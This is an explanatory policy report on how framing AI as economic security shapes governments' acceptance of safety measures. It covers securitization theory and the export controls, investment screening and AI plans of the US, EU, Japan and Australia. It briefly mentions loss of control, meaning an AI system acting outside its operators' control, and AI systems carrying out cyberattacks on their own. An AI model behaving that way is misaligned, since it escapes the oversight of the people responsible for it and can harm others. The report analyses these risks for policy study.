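# How treating AI as an economic security issue changes the safety measures governments accept

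## What economic security and securitization mean

Economic security means protecting a country's economy from coercion, dangerous dependence on others and the loss of key technology. In the 2020s governments added artificial intelligence to what they protect in this way, alongside computer chips and critical minerals. People who study AI policy disagree about how this affects safety. A government that sees AI as a strategic asset may become less willing, or more willing, to share what it knows about the dangers, test models with other governments and restrict its own companies.

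In February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "pro-growth AI policies" should come before AI safety regulation, according to Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the same administration used an export control, a trade law tool, to bar foreign nationals from two leading AI models in June 2026, and their developer, Anthropic, switched both off for every customer.

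### Economic security and its tools

Economic coercion works through dependence. A country that buys most of its chips, gas or cloud computing from one place gives the government there a way to threaten it. The European Commission's *Strengthening EU economic security* (2025) opens with a list of such pressures that includes tariffs and the "weaponisation of dependencies". Friendly governments can apply this pressure too. Szczepański (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, names the United States alongside China as a government that might coerce the EU. Europe also gains leverage when others depend on it. *Unveiling the European Union's Major Economic Security Update*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the Commission wants to identify those dependencies as well as Europe's own. A lead in AI is attractive because it could give a government this kind of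 leverage.

Governments have four main tools for economic security. Supply-chain measures are subsidies, stockpiles and purchasing rules that make a country less reliant on outside suppliers. In 2022, for example, the US Congress set aside $39 billion to subsidise domestic chip factories. A critical technology list is a government's official list of technologies it treats as vital to its security or prosperity. The European Commission published one in October 2023 and put AI among the four technologies whose risks it wanted member states to assess first. Officials use such a list to decide where to apply the other tools, and the list itself does not ban anything.

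Investment screening is government review of investments on security grounds. Inbound screening covers foreign investment in domestic firms. In 2018, for example, President Trump blocked Broadcom, then based in Singapore, from taking over the US chip company Qualcomm. Outbound screening covers domestic investment abroad. Current US rules bar Americans from some investments in China-linked firms that work on chips, AI systems or quantum technology, and require them to report others, according to the law firm Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*. Congress wrote this programme into statute in December 2025, and the Treasury has until March 2027 to issue revised regulations, according to HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026).

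An export control is a rule requiring a licence to supply an item or technology to foreign persons or countries. Since October 2022, US rules have required a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. Under US law, letting a foreign national inside the country have a controlled technology can also count as a "deemed export", so a company may need a licence to give its own foreign engineers access. When the Commerce Department relaxed the Anthropic order on 26 June 2026, it dropped the licence requirement, including for deemed exports, for one model and a list of named entities, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department's letter also mentioned "diversion risks", the export-control term for the chance that an item ends up with someone the government did not approve.

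Export controls target foreigners, but domestic sellers must obey them. An administration that dislikes regulating its AI companies can still regulate them quite severely through export controls.

An economic security frame is a way of presenting AI mainly as a strategic economic asset that a country must protect from rivals and from dependence. Officials can also present AI in other ways, for instance as a consumer product, a scientific field or a danger to everyone. The frame affects which arguments sound relevant when officials make policy, but it does not settle the policy.

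### How an issue becomes a security issue

In international relations, securitization is the process through which an issue comes to count as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures, for example when politicians start calling it a security matter. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, the central figures of what became known as the Copenhagen School, gave the theory its standard form in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They were less interested in whether a danger is real than in how a community comes to treat it as one.

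*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) applies the theory's five main parts to AI. Suppose a minister tells parliament that a rival country's lead in AI endangers the nation's survival, and asks for the power to take over private data centres without the usual hearings. The minister is the securitizing actor, who makes the claim. The nation is the referent object, the thing that supposedly needs protection. The rival's lead is the existential threat. Taking over data centres without hearings is the extraordinary measure, which normal politics would not allow. Parliament is the audience, which must accept the claim for it to succeed. If parliament does not accept it, the minister has made only a securitizing move.

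If the minister succeeds, the reward is permission to break rules. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) quotes the school's own description of securitization as "the move that takes politics beyond the established rules of the game". Wæver distrusted this permission and advised "less security, more politics". The move is also risky for whoever makes it. Vuori, in *Chinese Macrosecuritization*, borrows Wæver's comparison with raising a bet, in which a leader who declares an issue a matter of survival may lose more if the policy goes wrong.

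Critics argue that the original theory gives too much weight to words. Thierry Balzacq, a political scientist, objected that a security claim does not take effect just because the right person says it correctly. Whether it persuades depends on what else is going on at the time, what the audience already fears and how much power the speaker holds over the listeners. There is usually more than one audience, and Vuori points out that the people whose moral support a leader wants may differ from those who can grant formal powers. With AI, voters, legislators, companies and allied governments may all hear the same speech and respond differently. Sometimes the relevant audience consented years ago. US export control law, for example, lets the Commerce Department issue an order without a new vote in Congress, so an official who uses it has little need to persuade anybody.

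Another difficulty is deciding when securitization has succeeded. Stritzel (2007) quotes Buzan and Wæver's 2003 definition of securitization as a successful speech act that enables "a call for urgent and exceptional measures". A call for measures doesn't mean that they are adopted, and Vuori reports that scholars still disagree about whether support is enough or action must follow. Wæver held that securitization is neither necessary nor sufficient for security policy. Governments sometimes act without declaring a security threat, and sometimes declare one and do not act. So if officials described AI as a security matter and a strict measure came later, that sequence alone does little to show that the description led to the measure.

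*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) observes that the United States, the EU and China talk about AI threats in increasingly similar ways but govern AI quite differently. It attributes the difference to each system's institutions, which interpret and respond to threats according to their own habits. In China, for example, officials treat AI threats as challenges to social stability and national development, which leads to comprehensive regulation run by the state.

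Economic security does not obviously count as securitization. The strict 1998 definition requires an issue to be presented as an existential threat, and trade officials seldom claim that a foreign firm buying a chip designer threatens the nation's survival. *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation* (2023) uses the term more loosely, for the degree to which people see and govern something as relevant to security, ahead of other considerations such as individual rights or economic gain. This looser sense fits most economic security policy better, but the strict sense is still useful for identifying when a government goes further and claims emergency powers.

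The referent object, meaning the thing to be protected, is normally a state. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), Buzan and Wæver argued that securitization theory had concentrated on states and similar groups, which easily see one another as threats, and had neglected larger claims. They used the term macrosecuritization for security claims made on behalf of humanity, or at least something wider than a nation or region. Vuori lists the four cases they proposed: the Cold War, the campaign against nuclear weapons, climate change and the war on terror. The referent object in such cases need not be humanity, since each camp in the Cold War defended an idea of how people should live.

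In the case of AI, humanity itself is said to need protection. In 2023 a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Such claims have a practical weakness because no one has the authority to grant exceptional powers in response. Vuori observes that most countries have laws for national emergencies, but few have laws for global ones. Nathan Sears, a political scientist, studied early attempts at international control of atomic energy, the Biological Weapons Convention and AI. According to the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*, Sears argued that great powers put national power ahead of the survival of humankind whenever a danger is described mainly as a threat to the nation rather than to everyone.

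### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

People can describe a problem as a security issue without claiming an emergency. In their study of how American institutions talk about AI, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells borrow a distinction from climate policy research between three ways of describing a problem, each of which justifies a different kind of measure. In threat-based security language, speakers name an adversary and call for exceptional measures, such as secrecy or action without the usual constraints. In risk-based security language, they describe possible harms and call for precaution, including safety margins. In ordinary politics, they treat the problem as something they can manage and trade off against other goods.

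Suppose a new AI model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Three officials may be equally worried about it but respond differently. One who uses threat language will say that a hostile state or terrorist group is going to get hold of the model, and will want to cut off foreign access at once and keep the reasons classified. One who uses risk language will ask what would make an attack possible, and may propose testing models before release, limiting what they can do in biology and screening orders for synthetic DNA. One who treats the model as a matter of ordinary politics will ask what these tests cost, whether they slow down vaccine research and who should pay, and the legislature will settle on a compromise.

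Threats and risks differ partly in how they lead to harm. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, describes threats as direct causes of harm and risks as the conditions that make harm possible. For example, a burglar is a threat and an unlocked door is a risk. Catching the burglar ends the threat, but the door has to be locked every day, which is why risk language tends to produce long-term precaution. Corry therefore argues that framing an issue as a risk is a separate process from securitization, with its own dangers. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells treat it as a milder form of securitization. They warn that threat language lets states bypass normal decision-making and pulls resources away from other priorities, while risk language can spread a vague and permanent sense of insecurity.

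They also point out that many AI rules need no security language. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of models above a certain size to report on their training and test results. Aviation and pharmaceutical companies have had similar duties for decades. But they think a regime in which the government registers, monitors and controls every AI system above some level of capability would probably need securitization first.

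Economic security does not fit neatly into this division. The Commission's phrase "weaponisation of dependencies" combines both sides of it. A dependency is a condition that makes harm possible, so officials who worry about dependencies are using the language of risk, while "weaponisation" implies someone who would use those dependencies to do harm. A government can lean towards either idea without changing its vocabulary much. It will diversify suppliers and fund domestic research when it is thinking about resilience, but is more likely to impose controls when it is thinking about China.

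### Safety and security

*AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, explains that safety is the prevention of harm in general, including unintended harm, while security usually implies an attacker. For example, aviation safety deals with engine failures, while airport security deals with hijackers. Some languages use one word for both, as Chinese does with *ānquán*, including in discussions of AI.

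In February 2025 the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, became the AI Security Institute. The Center for AI Policy read the institute's new mission as covering harms with a clear perpetrator (biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse) and leaving out the possibility that AI systems malfunction on their own. It compared this to ignoring the safety of an aeroplane and worrying only about who the pilot is. The comparison is fair as a reading of the wording, but a new name alone does not show what the institute's staff work on.

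The hardest case for the distinction is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its operators' control with no hostile person directing it. This is a safety problem by any definition. Some people call the AI system itself the enemy, but there is then no rival government to sanction or keep out, so the familiar tools of economic security are of little use.

Engineers use "AI security" in a still narrower sense. Axios reports that to them it means protecting the model itself from hacking, data breaches and deliberate corruption of its training data. A government could do this well and still release an unsafe model. But a stolen model is dangerous whatever its owner's safety rules were, so security and safety work overlap in practice. "Safety" also varies in meaning. Some experts use it to mean that a system works reliably, while others include bias and deepfakes. Here, "safety"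 covers serious harm from AI whatever its cause, including both misuse by an attacker and loss of control.

### Three measures and what accepting them means

Treating AI as an economic security issue is likely to affect three kinds of safety measure, because each requires a government to give up something it would then want to protect. The first is information sharing, in which a government or company passes on what it knows about AI risks, such as test results, incidents and newly found weaknesses. This may reveal what the country's best models can do. The second is joint evaluation, in which two or more governments, or a government and the developer, test a model together. This gives outsiders a close look at a valuable asset. The third is restrictions that a government puts on its own developers, such as limits on what they may release or to whom. These may slow down the firms that the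 government wants to succeed. All three measures matter most for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time.

A government can accept a safety measure in law, in practice, or only by declaration. A law gives somebody a duty to comply. A measure can also be practised without any law, as when a developer voluntarily gives a model to an AI safety institute (a government body that tests advanced AI, whatever its current name). The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 is an example of declaration only, since 28 countries and the EU promised to cooperate on AI risk but took on no duties. These forms do not rank simply from strong to weak. President Biden's reporting duty had legal force, but President Trump revoked it on the first day of the next administration. Practice can also come close to law. Under de facto licensing, companies wait for government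 approval before they release a model, although no law requires it.

We cannot predict from theory alone whether treating AI as an economic security issue will make governments more or less willing to cooperate. *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation* allows for both outcomes: governments that come to see a technology as a security issue may insist on unilateral control, or they may want multilateral agreement more than before because they fear an arms race. There are three views of how this framing affects AI safety.

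There are three views of how treating AI as an economic security issue affects safety measures. The first is that it crowds them out, because officials who equate a lead in AI with national security gain what *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes as "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". The second is that a security frame makes strict measures acceptable, including limits on domestic companies that legislators and voters would have refused if they had been proposed for safety alone. The third is that the frame mainly changes whom governments cooperate with. They still share information and test models, but only with trusted partners, the governments and firms they have cleared for early or restricted access.

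## How the US, the EU, Japan and Australia treat AI as an economic security matter

The US, the EU, Japan and Australia are protecting different things, so which of the three views is right may depend on the country. American officials mostly want to keep a lead over China. The European Commission wants to stop European technology from leaking out and to make Europe less dependent on foreign suppliers. Japan's cabinet also wants to depend less on foreign suppliers, and would like other countries to need Japanese products. Australia has no frontier developer of its own, and its ministers mostly write about attracting AI investment on good terms.

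A government that buys its AI models from abroad also gives up much less by accepting the safety measures than one whose own companies build models. It has good reason to want to know how the models it buys behave.

### The United States

The list of critical and emerging technologies is the mildest of the American instruments. The National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates science policy, drew it up in 2020 and revised it in 2022 and 2024. It covers technologies that are "potentially significant to U.S. national security", and AI is one of 18 fields in the 2024 version. The AI entry includes large language models and methods for testing AI systems and making them safer. Safety research therefore counts, like the models themselves, as something the United States wants to be good at. The council told agencies not to read the list as a set of priorities for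 policy or funding, so a listing imposes no burden on anyone.

The US chip export controls of October 2022, which also cover the machines for making advanced chips, have had much more effect. Officials said China would use such chips for weapons, military planning and surveillance. Nvidia, the main supplier, then designed slightly weaker chips for the Chinese market, and a year later the Commerce Department tightened the rules to cover those as well.

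Economic security can also be an argument for selling chips. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that the US should sell China enough chips to keep its developers dependent on American technology. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, which earlier rules had blocked, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Supporters of the controls and supporters of the sales both wanted to give the US an advantage over China, but they disagreed about whether that advantage comes from withholding chips or supplying them.

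President Biden ordered the outbound investment rules in August 2023, and they took effect in January 2025. The order responded to a concern that American investors bring Chinese firms not only capital but also "intangible benefits" such as management advice and introductions to other investors. For AI, the Treasury based the limits on the amount of computation used to train a model. Americans may not invest in a Chinese company that is developing a model trained with more than 10^25 operations (ten trillion trillion arithmetic steps), and they must report investments in companies developing models above a much lower computation threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the ban starts at 10^24 operations.

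That biological threshold reflects a worry that safety researchers share, that a model could help someone design a pathogen. But the rule applies only to investments in "countries of concern", which at first meant China, including Hong Kong and Macau. It would not apply to an American company training the same model with American money. When Congress wrote the programme into statute in December 2025, it added Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela to the countries covered, and hypersonic systems and high-performance computing to the technologies.

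In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, an export control rule that sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen partners, including Japan, Australia and ten EU members, could buy advanced chips with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost none. All other countries, including the remaining 17 EU members, faced caps on the total computing power that companies could ship there.

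The rule also put model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, under export control for the first time. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Companies would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, although recipients in the 18 partner countries could largely get them without one. The rule did not cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It also did not cover closed models less capable than the best open ones, since there was little point in restricting them when anyone could download a better model.

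Officials justified the rule partly on AI safety grounds, writing that advanced models could make it easier for non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction and could support powerful cyberattacks. But the rule restricted who could hold the weights and did not limit what a model could do for its users. A developer could have offered such a model to the public through a chat window, as long as the weights stayed where they were. The June 2026 order against Anthropic went further by covering access to the models themselves.

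In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Both administrations made economic security arguments. Biden's wanted to keep the most valuable technology close to home, and Trump's wanted American companies to sell it widely before a rival did. Neither argued that the rule did too much or too little for safety.

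The White House set out the Trump administration's approach in *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. The plan opens with a statement by President Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". It aims to keep China, or allies who buy Chinese systems, from eroding the American lead. It proposes removing regulations, building data centres and power plants faster, exporting complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies, and enforcing the chip controls more strictly.

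The plan also calls for safety research on how models work internally and how to control them. It directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body formerly called the US AI Safety Institute, to test frontier models for national security risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. But the plan relies on developers' cooperation and puts no new duty on them, which fits the administration's view that regulation is one of the obstacles to winning.

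### The European Union

The European Commission's *European Economic Security Strategy* (June 2023) named four kinds of risk: fragile supply chains, attacks on critical infrastructure, technology leakage, and economic coercion. Officials put AI under leakage because they feared that AI, advanced chips or quantum technology developed in Europe could strengthen the armed forces or intelligence services of hostile states. They also wanted to keep Europe's "technological edge".

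The strategy also set criteria for choosing which technologies to examine first: how far a technology could transform the economy, whether a state might merge its civilian and military uses, and whether someone might use it to violate human rights. A model that causes an accident or escapes its operators' control does not meet the second or third criterion, since both require somebody to misuse it. The critical technology list that the European Commission (2023) published that October follows from this strategy. It covers ten areas, and AI is near the top because of the risk of leakage.

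In January 2025 the European Commission asked member states to review their companies' investments in chips, AI and quantum technology outside the EU, going back to the start of 2021 (*Commission Recommendation (EU) 2025/63*, 2025). Member states had not been collecting this information systematically, so the first aim was to find out what investments were being made. The Commission again named "technology leakage" as the danger. The text resembles the American rules in places. It covers generative AI systems whose training took more than 10^25 operations, and it describes the non-financial help that venture capital brings in almost the same words as President Biden's order.

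The Commission recommended that member states carry out a "country-neutral" review of outbound investments. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *The EU Commission Urges Member States to Review Outbound Investments* contrasts this with the American list of hostile countries. Member states may still look more closely at some destinations, for example where a government has violated the UN Charter. The recommendation is not binding and gives them no power to block investments. They had until 30 June 2026 to report their findings. Shortly before that deadline, the law firm Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* reported that the Commission was considering an EU-wide review mechanism but had published no details.

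By December 2025 the European Commission was at least as worried about dependence as about leakage. In a communication that month, it announced a "paradigm shift" from reacting to pressure towards using its tools in advance, and warned that Europeans must sometimes be ready to "accept economic costs" for security. Its rough test for a dangerous dependency includes whether a single foreign country, or its companies, controls 60 per cent or more of the EU's supply, and whether that country has already used such a position to apply pressure.

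AI is a minor subject in the Commission's text, despite the attention it gets elsewhere. One of the text's six high-risk areas is leadership in critical technologies, but the worked example there is quantum computing. AI models appear under sensitive data, in a list of things foreign owners might exploit that also includes ports, telecoms and financial networks. The passages on digital services in general may matter most for AI. There, the Commission lists reliance on a single cloud provider and "kill switches" among the dangers. After the US order against Anthropic in June 2026, a European company that had built its products on the two models would have lost access to them, even though the order was not meant to put pressure on Europe.

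None of the six areas concerns how AI models behave. The EU covers that in a separate law, the AI Act of 2024, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. This separation could help safety, since trade officials have no direct say over the Act's requirements. It could also leave the officials who decide on funding, procurement and trade with no particular reason to consider safety.

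The revised investment screening regulation does address the two subjects together and, unlike the earlier texts, is binding. The European Parliament approved it on 19 May 2026 by 508 votes to 64, with 90 abstentions (European Parliament, *Screening of foreign investments in the Union*, 2026). Member states' governments formally adopted it on 8 June (Council of the EU, *European economic security*). It applies from 17 January 2028 to deals that close after that date and are not already under review (Clifford Chance, *New EU FDI Screening Regulation to apply from 17 January 2028*, 2026). Until then, the 2019 regulation applies, which does not require member states to have a screening system.

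Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026), every member state must require approval before a foreign investor gains real influence over a company that works in certain sensitive fields. The reasons given in the preamble include technology leakage and economic coercion. The national authority has 45 days for a first review and may then investigate further. It can approve the investment, attach conditions or prohibit it. Other member states and the Commission can comment, but the country where the company is based decides.

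The regulation uses terms from the AI Act to define the AI companies it covers, which an annex lists in two groups. The first involves "general-purpose AI models", or AI systems built on them, "suitable for the development of space or defence application". The second involves general-purpose models "with systemic risk", or systems built on them. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and a model has systemic risk if it is powerful enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes systemic risk if training the model took more than 10^25 operations.

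The wording about space and defence is ambiguous. The more natural reading is that a general-purpose model with systemic risk always counts, while any other general-purpose model counts only if it suits space or defence work. If the wording applied only to the systems, every general-purpose model would be covered whatever its use, and there would be no need to list those with systemic risk separately.

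Suppose a foreign company wants a controlling stake in a European developer whose newest model passes the threshold. The model's classification under the AI Act already requires the developer to assess the model's risks, and from 2028 it will also require the buyer to get approval. When AI regulators classify a model as risky, they will therefore also make its developer harder to sell. That could give companies another reason to argue against the classification, though a developer that wants protection from a takeover might welcome it.

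The regulation forbids discrimination between non-EU countries, so an American buyer needs approval just as a Chinese one does. It is stricter about investors controlled by foreign governments, because member states must tell one another and the Commission about those cases. It also covers investors based in the EU but under foreign control. It does not require approval for a foreign company that sets up a new AI laboratory in Europe rather than buying into an existing one. In the European Commission's *EU strengthens its foreign investment screening framework* (2026), trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič described the purpose as protecting critical technologies, infrastructure and supply chains while keeping Europe open to investment.

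### Japan

Japan was early to put economic security into a single law, the Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022. The act lets the government subsidise the supply of critical goods, check equipment before operators of essential infrastructure install it, fund research into critical technologies (including AI) and keep sensitive patents secret. Officials count cloud computing as a critical good, which allowed the economy ministry to use the act to subsidise AI computing. In April 2024 it offered five companies up to 72.5 billion yen to build capacity, so that Japanese developers would rely less on foreign cloud providers.

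A Japanese government panel proposed amendments to the Economic Security Promotion Act in February 2026, according to MLex's *Japan to amend Economic Security Promotion Act to address emerging risks* (2026). The panel called for stronger supply chains, support for strategically important projects abroad, an economic security think tank with links to the government, and protection for sensitive data, but none of these proposals deals with the behaviour of AI models. Kimi Onoda, the minister for economic security, told the panel's chair that the cabinet aimed to submit a bill in the next session of parliament.

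The Japanese government's main document on AI itself is *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (July 2026). The cabinet had adopted the first plan only in December 2025, and the government attributes the need for a new one so soon to the speed of change, especially the spread of AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks by themselves. It writes that how well a country uses such agents now directly affects its economic power and defence.

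The plan has two strategic aims, both drawn from earlier Japanese thinking about economic security. One, "strategic autonomy," means that Japan should not depend too heavily on any one country or company for any part of what AI needs, from minerals to software. In practice, Japan would run several models side by side and be able to carry on if a supplier cut it off. The government's own example is GENAI, a system it is rolling out to 180,000 officials and wants to avoid tying to any one model or supplier.

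"Strategic indispensability" means making other countries depend on Japan, so that Japan has something to bargain with if a supplier threatens it. Japan makes a good deal of the equipment and materials used in chips and data centres, and the plan aims to strengthen that position. The plan also backs AI for robots and for particular industries, where Japanese factories and hospitals hold data that foreign developers lack. The Commission similarly looks for areas where others depend on Europe, but Japan gives this idea a much more central place.

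The Japanese government names no adversary in these passages. Its phrase "any particular country or company" could refer to China, but equally to American model developers and cloud providers. The plan's governance chapter does discuss less specific adversaries, namely terrorists, fraudsters and hackers who use AI.

In that governance chapter, the government describes three types of risk: technical risks such as a chain of malfunctions that causes a large failure, social risks such as lost jobs, and national security risks such as AI systems that carry out cyberattacks on their own. It promises more staff for Japan's AI Safety Institute, which is to test frontier models with a view to "deterring events that threaten national security" and to collect incident reports and share them with other countries. The government thus includes malfunction among the risks, but it explains the testing in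 terms of national security.

Japan also treats safety as a selling point. Its plan uses "trustworthy AI" as a slogan for what Japanese products should offer the rest of the world, which gives the government a commercial reason to care about evaluation and standards. That reason is much weaker in the American plan. The Japanese government still isn't keen on strict rules. Its plan relies mostly on voluntary steps by companies and repeats the ambition to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world".

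### Australia

The Australian Government's *List of Critical Technologies in the National Interest* is meant to guide investment, attract students and skilled workers, and focus international partnerships. The government states that the list "will not be used to regulate or control" the technologies. It names seven fields, including AI, for which it gives machine learning, specialised hardware and language processing as examples. The government chose fields where Australia has strengths to support, needs a reliable supply from abroad or has to keep up with what others are doing. It wants to protect economic prosperity, national security and, unusually for such a list, "social cohesion".

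Australia exercises control through foreign investment review instead. Since 2021, foreign investors have needed the Treasurer's approval to buy a direct stake in a "national security business", whatever the price. Among technology companies, this category mainly covers those that develop critical technology for military or intelligence use. The Treasurer can also call in other deals that raise security concerns. A foreign purchase of an Australian company that makes a civilian chatbot would therefore not automatically need approval on security grounds. EU member states, by contrast, will have to review a foreign purchase of a developer whose model carries systemic risk, even if the armed forces don't use the model.

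The National AI Plan of December 2025 is broader than either. Its three goals are to capture the opportunities of AI, spread the benefits and "keep Australians safe". For the third, the government relied on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute, and did not go ahead with the mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI it had proposed in 2024. Economic reasons probably played some part in that decision, since ministers were trying to attract data centres, but businesses had also argued that existing law was enough. Security plays little role in the plan, so the decision can't be attributed to treating AI as a security issue.

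The Australian Standards for AI, announced in 2026, show most clearly what Australia wants from AI companies. According to *Australia to develop world-first framework for AI investment*, from the government's trade and investment agency, Austrade, data centre operators will have to pay for their own new power supply and the full cost of connecting to the grid, cut their consumption when the grid needs it, and use water efficiently. AI developers will need the consent of Australian writers, artists and journalists before training on their work. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the purpose as "protecting our national interests" and giving investors certainty. The government expects to pass the law early in 2027.

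Australia's conditions on data centre investment restrict some of the world's most powerful companies, but they concern electricity, water and copyright. Austrade says that the government will set out its priorities for consumer safety separately, building on the work of the AI Safety Institute. It also says that no other government has legislated such a framework, but this is true only of the data centre rules, since the EU passed its AI Act in 2024. Australia can make these demands because companies want its land, renewable energy and stable legal system. Strict conditions mean fewer data centres and jobs for Australia, but they do not slow down a national champion, because foreign companies own the leading models.

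### The four governments compared

The table includes a column on whether model safety appears in the same document as the economic security aims, which is only a rough indicator. When safety is in the same plan, the same ministers have to weigh the two aims and could favour either. When it is in a separate law, as in the EU, it may be better protected from trade policy but have less influence on it. A mention in a plan commits a government to much less than a legal duty does.

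| Government | Thing to protect | Named danger | Main tool | Is model safety in the same document? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The American lead in AI | China obtains American chips, money or know-how, or its systems replace American ones abroad | Export controls on chips, limits on outbound investment | Yes in the 2025 Action Plan, which provides for research and voluntary testing. The Diffusion Rule cited misuse of models but controlled only where chips and weights went. |
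| European Union | Europe's technological edge and its freedom from foreign pressure | Technology leakage, coercion through dependence | Investment screening, with trade and funding tools | Not among the risk areas in the 2023 and 2025 papers. The screening regulation uses the AI Act's categories but adds no safety duties. |
| Japan | Strategic autonomy and strategic indispensability | Excessive dependence on any one country or company | Subsidies and supply-chain support | Yes, in a full section of the Second AI Basic Plan, including a larger role for the AI Safety Institute. |
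| Australia | Prosperity, national security and social cohesion | Interrupted supply of technology, and data centres that strain power and water | Foreign investment review, conditions on data centres | Yes in the National AI Plan. The technology list omits it, and the Standards deal mainly with infrastructure and creators' rights. |

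## The case that the economic security frame crowds out safety measures

Of the four governments, the United States offers the best evidence that an economic security frame crowds out safety measures, because it has the biggest lead to lose. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down so that safety work could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that when President Trump was asked about this a day later, he conceded that "we can put guardrails" but gave no details. He said the United States was ahead of China and should stay ahead, because "whoever wins AI wins".

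### How a lead becomes a reason to avoid rules

The argument starts from the belief that a country's wealth and military strength depend on leading in AI. Trump's January 2025 order on AI made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Many Democrats hold a similar belief. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites journalists who spoke privately with President Biden's senior officials and came away thinking that those officials cared more about keeping China behind than about any other AI problem.

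Safety rules usually delay releases. Suppose a law requires three months of outside testing before a company releases a new model. In ordinary politics, legislators would weigh the delay against the harm the tests might prevent. But if the country is only six months ahead of China, and officials think its strength depends on that lead, the law seems to give up half the lead. Anyone who supports the law then has to answer the charge that they want to help China.

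According to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), Trump said that people who wanted to put the brakes on AI were trying to "stop our progress, because we're leading China by a lot". Even Amodei, who supported a slowdown, wanted the United States to slow down only as far as it could without letting China catch up, according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026).

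The argument also affects which rules legislators hear about. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, where most of the 21 witnesses came from the technology industry. Leach found that speakers used their accounts of AI's future to support some kinds of regulation and dismiss others as unworkable or even anti-American. Democrats controlled the Senate at the time, so this way of arguing predates the second Trump administration.

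Officials who see AI as an asset also have a reason to keep quiet about it. Publishing a test of how well a model can break into computer systems also shows rivals how good the model is. Trump gave a similar reason for not working with China on AI: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Companies already keep much secret for commercial reasons. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, point out that military classification hides still more once armed forces use the same models. Outside researchers then find fewer faults, voters hear about fewer, and demand for rules weakens.

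When governments treat AI as an economic security issue, they are much more likely to accept safety measures aimed at an adversary, because these protect their country's lead in AI. Such measures include restricting chip exports, guarding model weights from theft and testing whether a model would help a terrorist make a weapon. A test for bad medical advice is harder to justify on those grounds. ORF Middle East, a think tank, adds that security is also more practical to pursue, because governments can often achieve it by enforcing existing cybersecurity and data protection law, whereas safety rules such as the EU's AI Act can take years of consultation.

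The argument is weakest in assuming that officials who value their country's lead in AI will reject safety rules. Biden's officials reportedly made competition with China their top priority, yet they still imposed the 2023 reporting requirement on large developers. They evidently thought it would set the country back little or not at all. So the argument also depends on officials believing that rules slow their companies down significantly.

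### The bet behind deregulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, law professor Gilad Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that a country should win the AI race first and deal with the risks later. Abiri argues that this makes sense only if the lead lasts, rules slow companies down, and being first helps national security more than rushed, poorly checked models harm it.

Abiri doubts that a lead in AI lasts. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power. These figures are now old, and a public ranking is a poor measure of military or economic strength. Abiri accepts that even a short lead could justify the risk if it brought a decisive advantage.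 Some strategists think a short lead would do so, because the leader could use AI to get further ahead.

Abiri's evidence that rules need not slow companies down comes mostly from other industries. After Congress gave the American drug regulator set deadlines and more resources, its median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. Regulators can evidently work faster, but ten months would still be a very long wait for an AI company. China is a closer comparison. Since 2023 it has required security assessments before companies offer chatbots to the public, and Baidu, a Chinese technology company, had to hold back its chatbot for about six months. This weakens the claim that only Western companies face rules, but it also suggests that checks before release can cause serious delays.

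Another objection is that American rules might also slow China. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) reports the argument that Chinese progress depends heavily on how fast American companies advance. If so, three months of testing would shorten the American lead by less than three months.

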